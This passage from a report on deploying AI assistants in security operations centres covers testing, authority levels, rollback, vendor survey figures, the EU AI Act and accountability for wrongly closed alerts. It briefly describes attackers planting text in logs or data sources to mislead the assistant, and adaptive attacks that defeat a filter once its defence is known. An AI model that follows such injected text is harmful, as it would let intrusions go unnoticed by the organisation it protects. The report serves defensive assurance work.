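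A model's performance at one stage also poorly predicted its performance at the next. When GPT-4o had to name the attack techniques in an article, only 28% of its answers were right, and it found 23% of the techniques that the experts had listed. A SOC might let such a model sort articles but not list the attack techniques in the report. The models in this test are old, so we can infer little about current ones from these figures, but there is still good reason to test each task separately.

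*CyberThreat-Eval* contains no alerts, so it cannot support the claim about closing them. The test in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* comes closer to supporting it. The agent starts with only one alert, chooses its own searches in a working SIEM and decides when it has seen enough. The main failure was closing alerts after searches that returned nothing, which would have been hidden if the agent had been given the relevant file.

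For its own assurance case, the SOC should test the assistant on the SOC's own alerts, with exactly the tools and permissions it will have in use. The test should include searches that time out and log sources that have stopped sending data, since the assistant will encounter both in use. Analysts should also record how long they spend on alerts the assistant escalates unnecessarily.

### When old evidence stops counting

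A test result applies to the version tested. Hahn and colleagues gave four models the same tools and five sample requests. On the first request, only GPT-OSS 20B, the largest model, chose the right tool. On the third, it chose correctly but ran past the 20-minute limit, while the smaller models finished. Replacing one model with another can therefore remove one fault and introduce another.

A new prompt has similar effects. If someone adds "avoid unnecessary escalations" to reduce the workload, the assistant may also close more alerts about real attacks. A new data source can mislead it with outdated pages or give attackers another place to insert text. Even if the assistant stays the same, a move to a new backup provider can make its old explanations wrong.

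*SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a proposed design for an agent in the SOC, requires every model update to reach a minimum recall on a test before deployment. This is sensible, but the test becomes less reliable if developers see which cases an update failed and adjust it until it passes, because they fit the system to those cases. The SOC should keep some cases that the developers never see and replace them regularly. A 1% limit on missed attacks requires about 300 unseen attacks per update, so justifying frequent updates takes a lot of work.

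Some evidence remains valid when the model changes. If testers have shown that the assistant's account cannot delete a log, that result holds for any model that uses the account. A SOC can reduce the work each update requires by basing as much of its case as possible on permissions and ordinary software rather than on how the model behaves.

A deeper problem is that the 3/n bound assumes future attacks resemble a random draw from the same population as the test, which is false when attackers adapt. Suppose the assistant misses 0.1% of attacks in a perfect test, and an intruder discovers that it always closes alerts about programs with a certain name. The intruder will use that name every time, and the assistant will miss 100% of this intruder's attacks. In the tests of the TRIS filter, the share of attacks that succeeded on one question set rose from 3% to 32% once the attackers knew about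 the defence.

Testing more random cases can't remove this weakness. Testers who know the system and try to fool it provide better evidence, but their results cover only the attacks they thought to try. The assurance case must therefore also show that an attack the assistant misses can do only limited damage.

### Four levels of authority

How much a SOC has to show depends on how much the assistant may do:

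| Level | On an alert like FIN-07 | Who decides | What the SOC must show first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inform | The assistant presents log entries and search results | The analyst | Analysts can open the evidence and see what the search left out |
| Recommend | It adds a verdict and a next step | The analyst | How often the verdict is wrong, and how often analysts accept a wrong one |
| Act after approval | It prepares the closure or an account lock and waits | A named person, for each action | The approver sees the evidence, has time to read it, and approves exactly what the system then does |
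| Act within limits | It closes the alert or locks the account alone | The manager who set the limits | A full assurance case for that action and that type of alert |

Authority applies to each action separately, so one assistant may have several levels of authority. It might search logs without approval, ask before locking an account, and only inform the analyst about alerts on finance machines.

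The risk of closing an alert is easy to underestimate because closing one changes nothing on the network. *SENTINEL-RL* lets the agent gather data without approval, requires a person to approve any configuration change, and blocks irreversible actions until someone approves them. But it shows people only the most critical alerts and archives the rest for "optional human review". A busy SOC may skip that review, so the design protects less against a missed attack than against a bad firewall change.

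The practitioners whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed disagreed about automatic action. One analyst considered it too risky. Another argued that acting late is worse than acting wrongly, since an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. This is a good argument for an ordinary office account, because the locked-out employee will complain and the SOC will learn of its mistake. It is weaker for an account that runs a payment system or a hospital ward, where a day's lockout may do serious harm. Wrongly closing an alert produces no complaint, so it can be more dangerous than wrongly locking an account, even though anyone could reverse it with a click.

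### Limits, rollback and a way back to manual work

The access system should enforce the assistant's limits, because an injection can override instructions in the prompt. Before each closure, ordinary software can check the type of alert, the machine, the completed searches and whether the approval has expired. It can also cap the number of closures per hour, so that a sudden fault does not close a whole night's alerts before anyone arrives. The software rejects any request outside these limits and notifies an analyst.

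*SENTINEL-RL* also requires the agent to write a rollback script to undo each action it proposes. The script is model output too, so the SOC has to test it before relying on it. For common actions, staff should write and test the rollbacks in advance and let the agent choose from that list. Some effects cannot be undone. Reconnecting a server does not recover orders lost while it was disconnected, and reopening the ticket on FIN-07 does not reverse the theft of payroll data. Reopening a ticket also helps only if the logs still exist.

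The SOC has to be able to switch the assistant off and keep working. If the assistant closes 400 alerts a day, each of which would take an analyst 15 minutes, switching it off adds 100 hours of work a day, or more than twelve eight-hour shifts. A SOC that has reduced its staff to match the assistant's output cannot absorb this. The SOC needs an order of priority for the backlog, people it can call in, and regular practice with the assistant off. If managers know that switching the assistant off would bring the SOC to a halt, they may leave it running even when it is faulty.

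### What working SOCs have delegated

Two detailed accounts of assistants in working SOCs appeared at WOSOC, a workshop on SOC operations, in February 2026. In both SOCs, a person kept the authority to decide.

Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, in *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, describe a test of the Companion that preceded the trial with 108 tickets. Two of the researchers who had built the Companion worked through eight real tickets, each once by hand and once with its help. They alternated the order, because anyone who sees a ticket for the second time already knows much of the answer. The order made a large difference:

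| Order | By hand | With the Companion | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand first (4 tickets) | 63.6 min | 27.8 min | 56% |
| Companion first (4 tickets) | 41.6 min | 39.9 min | 4% |
| All 8 tickets | 105.1 min | 67.7 min | 36% |

The paper reports an average time saving of about 40%. Comparing only the first attempt at each ticket removes the effect of familiarity and gives averages of 15.9 minutes by hand and 10.0 with the Companion, a saving of 37%, though the two averages come from different sets of four tickets. A saving of about a third is plausible for these two users. The researchers acknowledge that they knew the tool well and had a stake in the result. They did not measure how often the Companion's verdicts were right.

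In one ticket, an alert warned of a possible attack on a database through a public web server. The Companion called the alert malicious because of its name and the outside address's poor reputation, and recommended isolating the machine and blocking the address. The analyst told it to look at the actual traffic. The visitor had requested a picture, and the word "Reverse" in the file name had triggered the rule. If the Companion had been authorized to act alone, it might have taken a web server offline over a false alarm.

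The second account comes from a multinational company, where two researchers worked in the SOC between July and November 2025. They and the SOC's analysts built three tools. One drafts a description of how an incident happened, another writes SIEM queries, and the third finds machines that have stopped reporting to the security software and drafts an email to their owners. *Non-Disruptive Disruption*, by Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, and the later paper by Hahn and colleagues both describe this deployment.

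The tool that writes accounts of incidents must write "Not available in provided data" when a detail is missing. An append-only log records the tool's inputs and outputs and the analysts' feedback. The query tool at first gave generic or invented values because it could not read the alert. It improved after the researchers let analysts supply log text and collected worked examples from them.

Analysts treated everything these tools wrote as provisional. They checked whether they could understand a result quickly, whether similar inputs gave similar results, and whether checking took more effort than the tool saved. The design requires a person to review each email draft before it goes out. It also calls for the model to collect data from internal systems by itself, but the company's AI governance team had not approved this, so analysts had to supply the data by hand. This made the tool less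 useful, but the company was right to withhold access until someone had shown that it was safe.

The researchers measured adoption through observation and interviews but did not run a controlled test of speed or accuracy. One month after they left, two of the three analysts they asked said the tools were still in use. One said the team used them when it needed to, which suggests work could have continued without them.

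Both SOCs ran their models on infrastructure they controlled to keep incident data inside the organisation. The company's tools had to fit into 16 gigabytes of graphics memory, so the team chose Mistral 7B, a small model. Smaller models often perform worse, but the structure around them can make up for some of this. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* reports that its agent scored an F1 of 0.952 on a subset of the alerts with the small open model Qwen3.5 9B, about as good as with GPT-4.1. Local hosting also helps with assurance, because nobody outside can replace the model after the SOC has tested it, but it does not protect the model from false or malicious text in the logs.

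These deployments support letting an assistant inform analysts and recommend a next step, but they don't show how many attacks the assistant would miss if it closed alerts alone. The Thurner study also gives no error rate for the large company that already automates the triage of impossible travel alerts.

### A vendor's survey of autonomy

Strike48, a company that sells agent software to SOCs, surveyed 534 security and IT leaders in the UK, Canada and the US in the second half of 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine, 74% said they had deployed agents in their SOC. Thirty per cent of teams let agents act with high or full autonomy, 23% let them act within set boundaries, and 47% have people carry out the actions or approve them first.

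The leaders also named what they would need before trusting an agent to act alone:

| Requirement | Share of leaders |
|---|---|
| A record of accurate results on their own systems | 57% |
| A full audit trail, covering both actions and data | 53% |
| Limits enforced by technical means, not only by instructions | 46% |
| A precisely defined scope for each agent | 44% |
| A reliable way to undo any action | 40% |

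The list matches much of the assurance case above, but it records only what leaders want. The first requirement is the hardest to meet because a SOC that sees few attacks may need years to collect enough of them. The figures don't show whether the 30% had such evidence before they granted autonomy.

The magazine reports that the share with agents had risen from 36% in May, an increase too fast to accept at face value. Strike48's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2026) reports that the May survey covered only 100 leaders. Sampling error alone would not explain a rise of 38 points, but different respondents or question wording might. In May, 84% agreed that agents should do tier 1 work, but only 22% were ready to automate it. Strike48 benefits if readers conclude that everybody else already uses agents and that only a lack of trust holds them back. Evidence from working SOCs indicates that some of that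 distrust is justified.

### The EU AI Act and NIST's draft profile

The EU AI Act's detailed rules on logging and oversight apply only to systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires such a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can trace dangerous situations and monitor how it works. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.

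A SOC assistant probably falls outside the EU AI Act's high-risk class. That class includes safety components of critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity supply, but according to Recital 55, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. A recital guides interpretation of the Act but imposes no duties of its own. A tool that both detects intruders and controls the pumps of a waterworks would not meet the "solely" condition. The high-risk class also covers systems that employers use to monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour, so a company that used its SOC assistant to assess its staff could come under the high-risk rules.

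The EU has postponed the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as infrastructure and employment, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A SOC outside the high-risk class can still use Articles 12 and 14 as a checklist. Meeting them would show that people can trace and stop the assistant, but not that it recognises attacks.

In the United States, NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025) covers the security risks of AI systems and the use of AI for defence. It organises its advice by the outcomes in NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework, which many security teams already use. The December 2025 text is a preliminary draft, and NIST planned to publish an initial public draft in 2026. A SOC can use the preliminary draft to find gaps in its plans, but should not present agreement with it as compliance with a finished standard.

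### Who answers for a wrong closure

A model cannot be held responsible for a mistake, so people have to decide in advance who will be. The organisation that gave the assistant its authority should expect to answer to customers and regulators, regardless of what it can later recover from the vendor. Contracts and national law determine who pays. If an outside company runs the SOC, its contract should state which alerts it may close automatically and who bears the loss if one is closed wrongly.

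Inside the organisation, whoever makes a decision should be responsible for it. If the assistant informs or recommends, that is the analyst who closes the alert. If it acts after approval, that is the person who approved the action. *SENTINEL-RL* would record the approver's identity for every action, but not whether they had a fair chance to judge it. Someone who has to approve 200 closures in an eight-hour shift has less than two and a half minutes for each. If they approve a wrong one, the manager who set that pace shares the responsibility.

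When the assistant closes an alert alone, no analyst has made a decision, so the manager who signed the assurance case answers for the closure. The vendor answers to the SOC for any defect it concealed or failed to fix. Suppose the assistant had closed the FIN-07 alert on its own at 02:17, and the payroll data had appeared for sale three weeks later. The analyst on shift would never have seen the alert, so the manager would have had to explain why the assistant was allowed to close alerts on a finance workstation and why the software accepted a closure after a failed lookup.
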